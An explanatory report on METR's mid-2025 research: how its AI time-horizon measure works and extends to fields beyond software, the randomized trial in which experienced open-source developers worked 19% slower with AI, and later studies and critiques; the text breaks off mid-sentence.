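# METR in the third quarter of 2025: the developer productivity trial, time horizons beyond software, and the GPT-5 evaluation

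## METR and the time-horizon measure, in software and in other fields

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what the most advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and later became independent, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. METR runs on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, METR researcher David Rein explained that the organisation's main worry was that AI systems would come to do most of the work of AI research, and progress would then outrun anyone's ability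 to check the results for safety. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the possible acceleration of AI research by AI tools a "top priority". This acceleration could show in what AI systems finish alone or in how fast human developers work with AI, and METR tracks both.

METR's three main publications of the third quarter of 2025 came within a month of each other. On 10 July it released a randomized controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Such trials assign conditions at random so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. On 14 July METR extended its best-known measure, the time horizon, to fields outside software. On 7 August it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 for catastrophic risk. METR gives confidence intervals for its main estimates, usually at the 95% level. If a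 study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score, is useful only briefly. Models fail nearly all of it at first, then improve until they reach the ceiling, and nobody can compare their scores with those on the harder benchmark that follows. Rein also objected that by 2025 models could solve olympiad mathematics but could still fail at errands slightly harder than booking a flight, a weakness that tests of expertise don't reveal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a single scale for old and new systems, based on how long the same work takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR estimates that the model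 succeeds half the time.

The scale needs tasks of very different lengths. METR's 2025 task suite had about 170, from three sources:

- HCAST: 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from one minute to around 30 hours. One of middling length, at 56 minutes, asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules.
- RE-Bench: seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours.
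- SWAA: 66 single-step items of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password.

METR first measures how long tasks take people. For HCAST, it paid professionals to do the tasks in the same computer environment that the models would use, with bonuses for finishing and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. METR leaves out failed attempts because, as Rein explained, people fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as getting bored or never having used a key tool. METR had no usable timings for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long each would take.

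Each model then makes about eight attempts at every task, working inside a scaffold, a simple program that lets it run Python and shell commands. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks that yield a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a human level.

Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues found the relation surprisingly tidy: the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation between tasks in average success. So for each model they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

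P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply the model's odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The base-2 logarithm follows *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

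For a model with a 100-minute horizon and β = 0.6, a 200-minute task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so x is −0.6 and the predicted success rate is about 35%. A 25-minute task is two halvings shorter, so x is 1.2 and the rate is 77%. The same arithmetic gives the 80% time horizon, the task length at which METR estimates an 80% success rate. That rate requires x of about 1.39, or 2.3 halvings at this slope, so the model's 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons in their data.

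The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time a model spends working. Models usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are based on people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to what a new hire could do in two hours, which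 may take someone who knows the project only minutes.

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. Growth looked faster among models from 2024 alone, with a doubling time of three to four months, but Kwa and colleagues would not extrapolate from so few data points. By September, Rein thought, with very low confidence, that a four-month doubling time had predicted the newer models better than a seven-month one.

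The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic timing error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. METR enlarged the task suite in January 2026 and reported that the new estimates mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026), though 29% of the 228 tasks used expert values instead of measured times.

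Nguyen and Fithian point out that for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts how difficult a task is for AI. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

### Nine benchmarks from other fields

All of this work concerned software and research engineering. METR chose these fields partly because its main worries depend on software and AI research skills, and partly because a program can grade the answers. AI developers had also focused their training on these fields, so a measure limited to them may overstate the models' abilities. Rein accepted this as a fair objection. The July extension, Kwa and Cheng's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, was a first attempt to find out by how much.

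Kwa and Cheng took nine existing benchmarks, covering scientific questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use, questions about videos, driving and simulated robotics, and converted models' existing scores into time horizons. This required an estimate of how long each task takes a human. METR had spent heavily on timing its own tasks, but for most of the other fields, Rein said, it used "scrappier" estimates. For the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, a preliminary version of the analysis divided the average human time by the human success rate, so that a question most contestants miss counted as longer than the average time spent on it.

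Multiple-choice tests needed a correction for guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that can solve half the questions and guesses on the rest scores about 62.5%. Kwa and Cheng added the guessing rate c to the curve, which becomes c + (1 − c) × σ(…), and calculated the horizon from the σ(…) term, which excludes the effect of guessing.

METR's method for estimating h and β depended on how much detail the benchmark's publishers had released. Where scores existed for each task, or for groups of tasks by difficulty, METR used maximum likelihood to find the values of h and β that made the observed pattern of successes most probable. Often only a total score was available. Two unknowns can't be determined from one number, so in those cases METR assumed β = 0.6 and solved for h.

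That assumption can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 25 minutes and a model scores 77%. With β at 0.6, its horizon is 100 minutes, as in the example above. With β at 0.3, the same score would give a horizon of 400 minutes. The slope stops mattering only when a model scores close to 50%, because the horizon is then about the length of the tasks themselves. A horizon far above or below the benchmark's task lengths is an extrapolation, and is less reliable than one within their range.

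Kwa and Cheng also dropped benchmarks on which the fitted slopes were mostly below 0.25. At β = 0.25, a model would still succeed on 27% of tasks sixteen times longer than its horizon, so length is a weak predictor of difficulty. The horizon estimate also becomes very sensitive to small changes in success rate. If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 55%, its horizon grows by about 74% at that slope, compared with 26% at a slope of 0.6.

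In mid-2025, leading models had time horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes on scientific questions, mathematics and coding, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own task suite, the horizon was a little under two hours and had recently been doubling about every four months, which is within both ranges. This was the comparison's most useful result, because it made it less likely that METR's choice of tasks had produced the trend.

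Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The main example is OSWorld, a benchmark of small chores on an ordinary desktop, where an AI system has to work by looking at the screen and clicking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that people scored about 73% on it with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Rein recalled that the growth rate was similar to that in the other fields. If so, the gap is five to seven doublings, or roughly two years at four months per doubling.

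The first guess at why it was so large, posted with the preliminary graph, was that models took in long texts well but acted incoherently over many steps, which would make them less useful in almost any job. Readers replied that weak vision and clumsy mouse control were more likely causes. METR (2026), a METR author's later note on the measure's limits, also named poor perception. Rein remained confused about the cause. Poor perception seems the more likely explanation, and it would make the result less relevant to AI research, most of which people can do through text and a command line.

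Self-driving improved more slowly than anything else in the comparison. The time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Readers of the preliminary graph objected that Tesla was notoriously behind and that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, would show the state of the art. But Waymo published figures for crashes and injuries, not for disengagements (moments when a human has to take over), so there was no comparable data series. The slow rate may therefore reflect Tesla as much as the field.

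### Where task length stops working

The method broke down on two kinds of task, one of which was answering questions about videos. The obvious stand-in for human time is the length of the video, and the preliminary graph used it. An error in the units at first gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of about 5,000 minutes on a benchmark whose longest videos last an hour. The corrected figure of 80 minutes was still misleading, because a practised person does not watch an hour of video to answer one question about it. They skip to the likely passage or search the transcript, and may need only five or ten minutes. Models also did about as well on long videos as on short ones, so the point where the success curve crosses 50% means very little.

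Price also failed to predict models' success on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, each with the fee the client paid. OpenAI found no correlation between the two, although a fee ought to be a decent proxy for hours of work. METR's 2026 note still had no explanation. A remark by Rein about market rates in general may provide part of one. He said that market rates reflect expertise as well as time, and that expertise that takes a person years to acquire is often easy for AI.

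METR's progress report overstated the result when it said that extending the measure beyond software "validated the time horizon methodology". Kwa and Cheng removed benchmarks where task length did not predict success, so the remaining ones were bound to look suitable for a measure built on task length. Rein's own phrase, "some amount of validation", is more accurate. Nguyen and Fithian report that a later study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) tested a broad range of economically relevant tasks and found that the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success.

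A second selection effect comes from which benchmarks get built. Benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and the 2026 note acknowledges that METR does this too. Fields where AI performs very badly attract few benchmarks, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero yields no horizon. This helps explain why the extension found many fields near the software trend and few with very short horizons. Short horizons are easy to find outside the usual benchmarks. For example, the same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Several readers of the preliminary graph asked about law, medicine and accounting, but there were no results to show them.

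Even within a field, benchmark tasks are easier than the work they represent. Kwa and colleagues scored their software tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the other half, which gives the trend some support, but those tasks were still only mildly messy. Contest mathematics and multiple-choice science questions are even less messy than these software tasks.

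The size of the resulting gap is still disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had released on AI performance in their own daily work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference comes from extrapolating well past anything METR had measured, but a factor of 30 is large enough that the messiness of real work could also explain much of it.

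METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It says that other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In November 2026, METR moved further from its original task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

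## The developer trial: design, result and possible causes

In its randomized trial, METR timed experienced developers on tasks from their own open-source projects instead of using its automatically graded tasks. METR also considered this method promising as an early warning of its biggest worry, AI R&D automation, in which AI takes over or speeds up AI research.

### What earlier studies had measured

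METR's paper on the trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), compares the trial with six earlier studies, all of which found gains, from 21% to 65%. Some of these studies gave everyone the same task. Peng and colleagues found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to existing code. Those with AI were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Other studies measured developers' output in their ordinary jobs. Cui and colleagues pooled three such experiments, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those with Copilot produced 26% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project).

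Becker and colleagues wanted to avoid the weaknesses of both set tasks and output counts. Set tasks are artificial. Peng's programmers, for example, wrote a very basic web server, which needs no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembles a lot of the text that AI models learn from. AI can raise output counts without getting more done, by writing longer code that does the same thing or leading a developer to split one change into several pull requests. Newman (2025), a co-founder of Google Docs, adds in *Not So Fast*, a review of the trial, that developers in the 26% study defined their tasks after learning whether they would have AI.

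### How the trial worked

The sixteen developers who took part had contributed to their code repositories for an average of five years. On average, the repositories were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which could have tempted them to split their work into smaller tasks or lower their standards.

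Each developer began by listing real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to assign each issue to the AI-allowed or AI-disallowed condition. Because developers listed the issues before assignment, they could not choose tasks to suit the condition, and extra lines of code did not count as extra output.

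One issue concerned a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it wrongly returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to the AI-disallowed group, and the developer fixed it in 24 minutes.

On AI-allowed issues, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat, AI autocomplete and an agent that can search the project, edit files and run commands. METR supplied subscriptions and basic training. The usual models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were at or near the frontier when developers did most of the work, in February and March 2025. On AI-disallowed issues, developers could not use generative AI, including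 autocomplete, but they could still use ordinary search engines. In the Complex Systems podcast interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker compared this condition to software development in 2019.

Developers finished 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of them and not on the other 110. They submitted each solution as a pull request, which another contributor usually reviewed, and made any changes the reviewer wanted. They reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review, and the trial's outcome measure was the sum of the two times.

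Self-reported times can be unreliable, so METR also had developers record their screens. On the issues where METR could compare the two sources, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reports. For the few issues that had not gone through review by the end of the study, METR used the average post-review time for the same condition. Even extreme assumptions about these missing times left a slowdown of between 14% and 23%.

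### From a raw gap of 34% to 19%

The quantity METR wanted to estimate was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A positive S means a slowdown. Putting the raw averages into this formula gives 34%. But the coin flips had put slightly harder issues in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed ones. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, but it makes the slowdown look larger than it was.

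Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a log-linear regression, a model in which each factor multiplies the completion time:

log T = α + τA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of AI is τ, the difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues with the same forecast. A difference in log time corresponds to a ratio of times, so S = e^τ − 1. A τ of about 0.174 gives the published figure of 19%.

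The forecasts suit this purpose because developers made them before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. They also make the estimate more precise. Reinhart (2025) points out in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a statistics exercise using the trial's public data, that the issues varied greatly in size and that a model that ignores this treats the variation as noise.

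The AI-allowed issues had forecasts about 9% longer, so a rough adjustment for difficulty reduces the gap to about 22 to 23% (1.34 divided by 1.09). The remaining few points come from the regression's use of logarithms, which gives less weight to a handful of very long issues.

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with almost no slowdown or with one twice as large as the estimate. Becker and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the developers and then their issues, which produced a somewhat wider interval. Because the first interval barely excludes zero, the evidence that there was any slowdown is weaker than the precise figure of 19% suggests.

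### Measured time against expected time

METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accurate predictions. The table applies each group's average estimate, and the measured result, to a task that takes 60 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 60-minute task |
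|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

On such a task, the developers believed that AI had saved them 12 minutes when it had added about 11. The evidence for this mistake is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself. METR (2025) notes that the interval for the measured effect comes close to zero but stays far from what the developers forecast or later believed. For this reason, METR considered making "Developers Overestimate Speedup" the headline of its main graph. It kept the slowdown in the title because it trusted the measurement, and because playing down a result that was hard to reconcile with its own time-horizon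 work could have misled readers.

The developers gave the later estimate from memory, in answer to a single exit survey question about the study as a whole. They had more to draw on than most people do, because they had written down forecasts, logged their hours and taken notes on where AI helped. Becker concluded in the Complex Systems interview that such self-reports are unreliable, and that nobody should put much faith in surveys that ask AI researchers how much faster AI makes them.

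Developers' forecasts tracked actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 in both conditions. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on issues where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. The developers seem to have ranked their issues sensibly by how much AI would help, but expected it to save time on some issues where it slowed them down.

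### Where the time went

To see what developers did differently with AI, METR paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label each activity to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues excluded faulty recordings, cases of cheating, and recordings that differed greatly from the reported times. This left 74 issues to analyse, and developers were allowed to use AI on 44 of them.

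With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output (roughly six minutes of a 71-minute task) and 4% waiting for it (roughly three minutes). They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Because tasks took longer with AI, comparing shares makes the time savings look larger than they were. Newman adjusted for this and judged that developers spent about as long on testing and debugging as they did without AI, and that they saved a modest amount of time on research and coding, but less than they spent prompting, waiting and reviewing.

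This breakdown probably describes the milder cases. The researchers told Newman that it left out many of the issues with the largest slowdowns, partly because short videos cost less to label. The recordings are good evidence of how AI changed the work, but they can't account for the whole 19% slowdown.

### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown and checked them against surveys, interviews, recordings and subsets of the data. They found support for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

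Among the possible causes, the AI's low reliability has the most direct support. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor, and sometimes spent a long time checking and testing a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted all the changes and solved it by hand. Three quarters of developers said they read every line of the AI code they accepted, all developers said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes.

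Developers had to do much of that checking because the models lacked implicit context, the knowledge about a project that nobody has written down. A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it, but a model has only the line to work from. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make an edit. Lacking this context also slows people down, as it did the contractors who worked on METR's own code.

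The size and complexity of the repositories may have contributed to the slowdown. Developers said that models edited random parts of large files, or introduced as many errors as they fixed during a big reorganisation of the code. The evidence for this explanation is these remarks and a comparison with earlier studies, which mostly used small or new projects and found speedups.

Another possible cause is the developers' high familiarity with the code, which made them fast without AI. For roughly the second half of the issues, they rated in advance their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on those that needed little outside reference. AI was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, thought it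 had saved three hours. A maintainer said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

The Google trial offers some indirect support. AI helped its engineers, none of whom knew the code they had to edit. Those who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, although Paradis and colleagues could not rule out chance. If the pattern is real, familiarity with a particular project matters more here than general coding practice.

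The fifth explanation, over-optimism about AI, accounts for why the slowdown lasted. Developers could stop using AI whenever they liked, so a well-informed developer should have lost almost no time to it. These developers kept using it because they thought it was helping. Over-optimism can't be the whole explanation, because it only slows developers down if something else makes the tools slow to use.

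Several of the ten unclear factors could still matter:

- **Overuse because of the experiment.** Some developers said that taking part led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. According to Newman, those who described their use as normal had a smaller slowdown, but they still had one. They accounted for only 70 of the 246 issues.
- **Larger solutions.** Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, which might mean more thorough work. But the difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said their tasks had grown in scope had a smaller slowdown than the others.
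- **Ease instead of speed.** Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have accepted a slower pace for a more comfortable one.
- **Limited practice.** Results did not improve over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. The one developer recorded as having more experience than that was faster with AI, which at first suggested a large benefit from practice. A second developer then reported having misstated their experience, which was over 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them moves the estimate for the group from about 25% faster to roughly zero.

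The evidence against the six rejected factors is stronger. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions still had a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result. Cheating was rare. METR found three cases of AI use in 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed work, and it had already excluded a developer who cheated widely. Underuse doesn't explain the result either, since developers used AI in about 84% of the labelled AI-allowed recordings. Developers who completed all their assigned issues had a slowdown of 21%, so unfinished issues made little difference. Becker and colleagues also ruled out outdated models, the choice of outcome measure and the choice of statistical method.

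### Why no single cause stands out

METR randomized only access to AI. The randomization therefore supports the claim that allowing AI lengthened the work, but not any particular explanation for the slowdown. Familiar issues may differ from unfamiliar ones in many other ways, and the developers who experimented most with AI were not randomly selected.

The sample is also too small to separate the explanations. All 246 issues gave an interval from +2% to +39%, and a comparison between two halves of the data is much less certain. Testing 21 factors also makes misleading patterns likely. If none mattered and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one would still appear to matter. Becker and colleagues therefore call the factor analysis speculative and warn against relying on any single part of it.

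Some of the most plausible causes barely varied within the trial. Nearly every developer was an expert on a mature project, so there was no group of newcomers or small projects for comparison. Familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge also tend to occur together. Separating their effects would take a different experiment, such as one that randomly assigned developers to familiar or unfamiliar repositories, as well as to working with or without AI.

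Becker and colleagues listed six conclusions that the trial does not support:

- AI fails to speed up most software developers. The sample does not represent most software work.
- AI fails to speed up people in other fields, which the trial did not study.
- Future AI systems will not speed up these same developers.
- No better way of using the existing models would have helped. Cursor generated fairly little text per request, and more computation, better prompts or training on the specific repository might have changed the result.
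- Developers with far more experience of AI tools would also see no gain.
- AI slowed these developers on every task. By METR's estimates, a quarter of the developers were faster with AI overall.

METR's researchers thought the trial's result was compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. In August 2025, METR published a test of an AI agent on some of the trial's issues and began a second trial with newer tools and more developers.

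## Objections to the trial and what later studies found

METR listed Reuters, TechCrunch, Ars Technica and Fortune among the outlets that covered its work that summer. Reuters and TechCrunch limited the trial's result to some developers in their headlines, but people often repeated it as the simpler claim that AI makes developers slower. Fortune retold it as the fable of the tortoise and the hare. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, called the finding shocking because coding had been the strongest use of generative AI. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) wrote in *Are developers finally out of a job* that Twitter users thought the result was clearly wrong and Bluesky users thought it proved them right. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using the best tools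 of the time, when many studies relied on much weaker models.

In August 2025, METR explained that it had expected people to share the main graph without reading the paper, so it put the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of tasks into the graph's title and subtitle. METR had learned to do this after many people read its time-horizon paper as a claim about all tasks, rather than about software tasks that a program can score.

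### The main objections

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and Recht passed on another reader's rule of thumb that a result is fragile when its interval comes so close to zero. METR's progress report mentions a statistical replication by an economist. A separate 2026 re-analysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, examined how far the result might apply to other settings. It treats a trial's measured effect as the sum of the average effect across all settings, a difference due to that trial's conditions, and sampling error.

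METR's interval covers only sampling error. A single trial can't show how much results vary between settings, so the re-analysis used typical amounts of variation from collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own developers barely changed, and its interval still excluded zero. But the probability that AI slowed developers on average across settings was only 66 to 79%, and a repeat under other conditions could have found anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase. Those figures depend on how closely the variation in medical and economic trials matches the variation in trials of AI tools. Even so, having only one setting seems a bigger limitation than having only sixteen developers.

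Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, suspected that the participants were still learning, since 56% of them had never used Cursor before. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience with their tools. Over 90% of the participants had reasonable experience prompting language models, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill until they saw the result. Rush added that long practice with AI could make developers worse at working without it, which would raise the measured benefit even if the AI had not improved. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and the trial provided little evidence about those.

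Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript imitation of a web browser, had little experience of coding agents before the trial. Denicola's employer, Google, did not allow staff to use outside tools such as Cursor at work. Denicola still doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown, because the agent was easy to learn and the difficulty was getting its output to fit a project of a million lines. When Denicola used it to write many similar tests, it did not follow conventions that were obvious in neighbouring files, so Denicola had to keep checking the results and refining the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that was not in the relevant web standard.

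One of these test-writing tasks took 4 hours 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour. A single task proves little, since forecasts for work without AI were also sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But the account fits the low reliability and missing context that Becker and colleagues named as likely causes. Denicola found repetitive work more engaging with AI but did not think AI made it faster.

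Critics rightly objected that the projects were unrepresentative, a point METR had made itself. Later evidence suggests that this matters a good deal. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed developers at one software company and found that the gains from AI were concentrated in repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. METR also helped run a "man vs machine" hackathon with more than 100 coders to collect data on projects started from scratch (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025).

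Some critics distrusted the self-reported times, but the screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown. The lack of blinding is harder to dismiss, because developers knew whether they could use AI, and this could have affected how they worked or logged their hours. However, they expected AI to save time, which would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Bias would have exaggerated the slowdown only if they made a special effort when working without AI, which the trial can't rule out.

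The trial may also have missed heavy AI users, because anyone who refused to do half their work without AI would not have signed up. This was probably a small problem in early 2025, when agents were new, but it became the main problem in the second trial.

### An agent on the trial's own tasks

The slowdown also seemed to conflict with METR's time horizon estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and a model that can finish many hour-long tasks alone ought to save an expert some time on a two-hour task.

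METR's *Research Update* (2025), published on 12 August, describes a small experiment on this conflict. METR gave 18 of the trial's issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. METR ran each attempt against hidden tests that the maintainer had written for the original solution, and excluded runs in which the agent had found that solution online.

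The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. The time-horizon formula, with a slope of 0.6, predicts about 44% for a 78-minute task. Judged by tests alone, the trial's issues were about as hard for the model as METR's own tasks of similar length.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand to see whether a maintainer could merge them into the project without substantial extra work. None was fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

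| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. Except for errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. An automatic score can therefore correctly show whether code works but overstate how much of the job the agent has done. Training may widen this gap, because AI developers can most easily reward a model for results that a program can check.

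The experiment partly explains the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. Both are well below the 78 minutes that the maintainers took, so using the agent could still save time. But METR's reviewers made these rough estimates by comparing the agent's code with the finished human solution. A developer in the trial had no such solution to consult, and also had to write prompts, wait, and decide whether the agent's attempt was worth fixing.

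A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *METR Research Update* suspected that the choice of model had affected the result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to real software issues from the AI benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

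The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human solutions that these projects had accepted, so METR measured the models against that baseline. Even against that baseline, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. METR said this made the slowdown "slightly less surprising". The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise after feedback, so the result doesn't set a limit on what the models could do.

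### The second trial

METR began another randomized trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It recruited 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again assigned tasks at random, but many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time without supervision.

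Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). A task that took an hour without AI would take about 49 minutes in the first group and 58 in the second. Both intervals include zero. The shift from +19% to −18% also doesn't cleanly measure progress in AI, because six of the original sixteen developers did not return.

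Some posts online presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had called the data too compromised to be reliable. METR's distrust came from problems at almost every stage of the trial:

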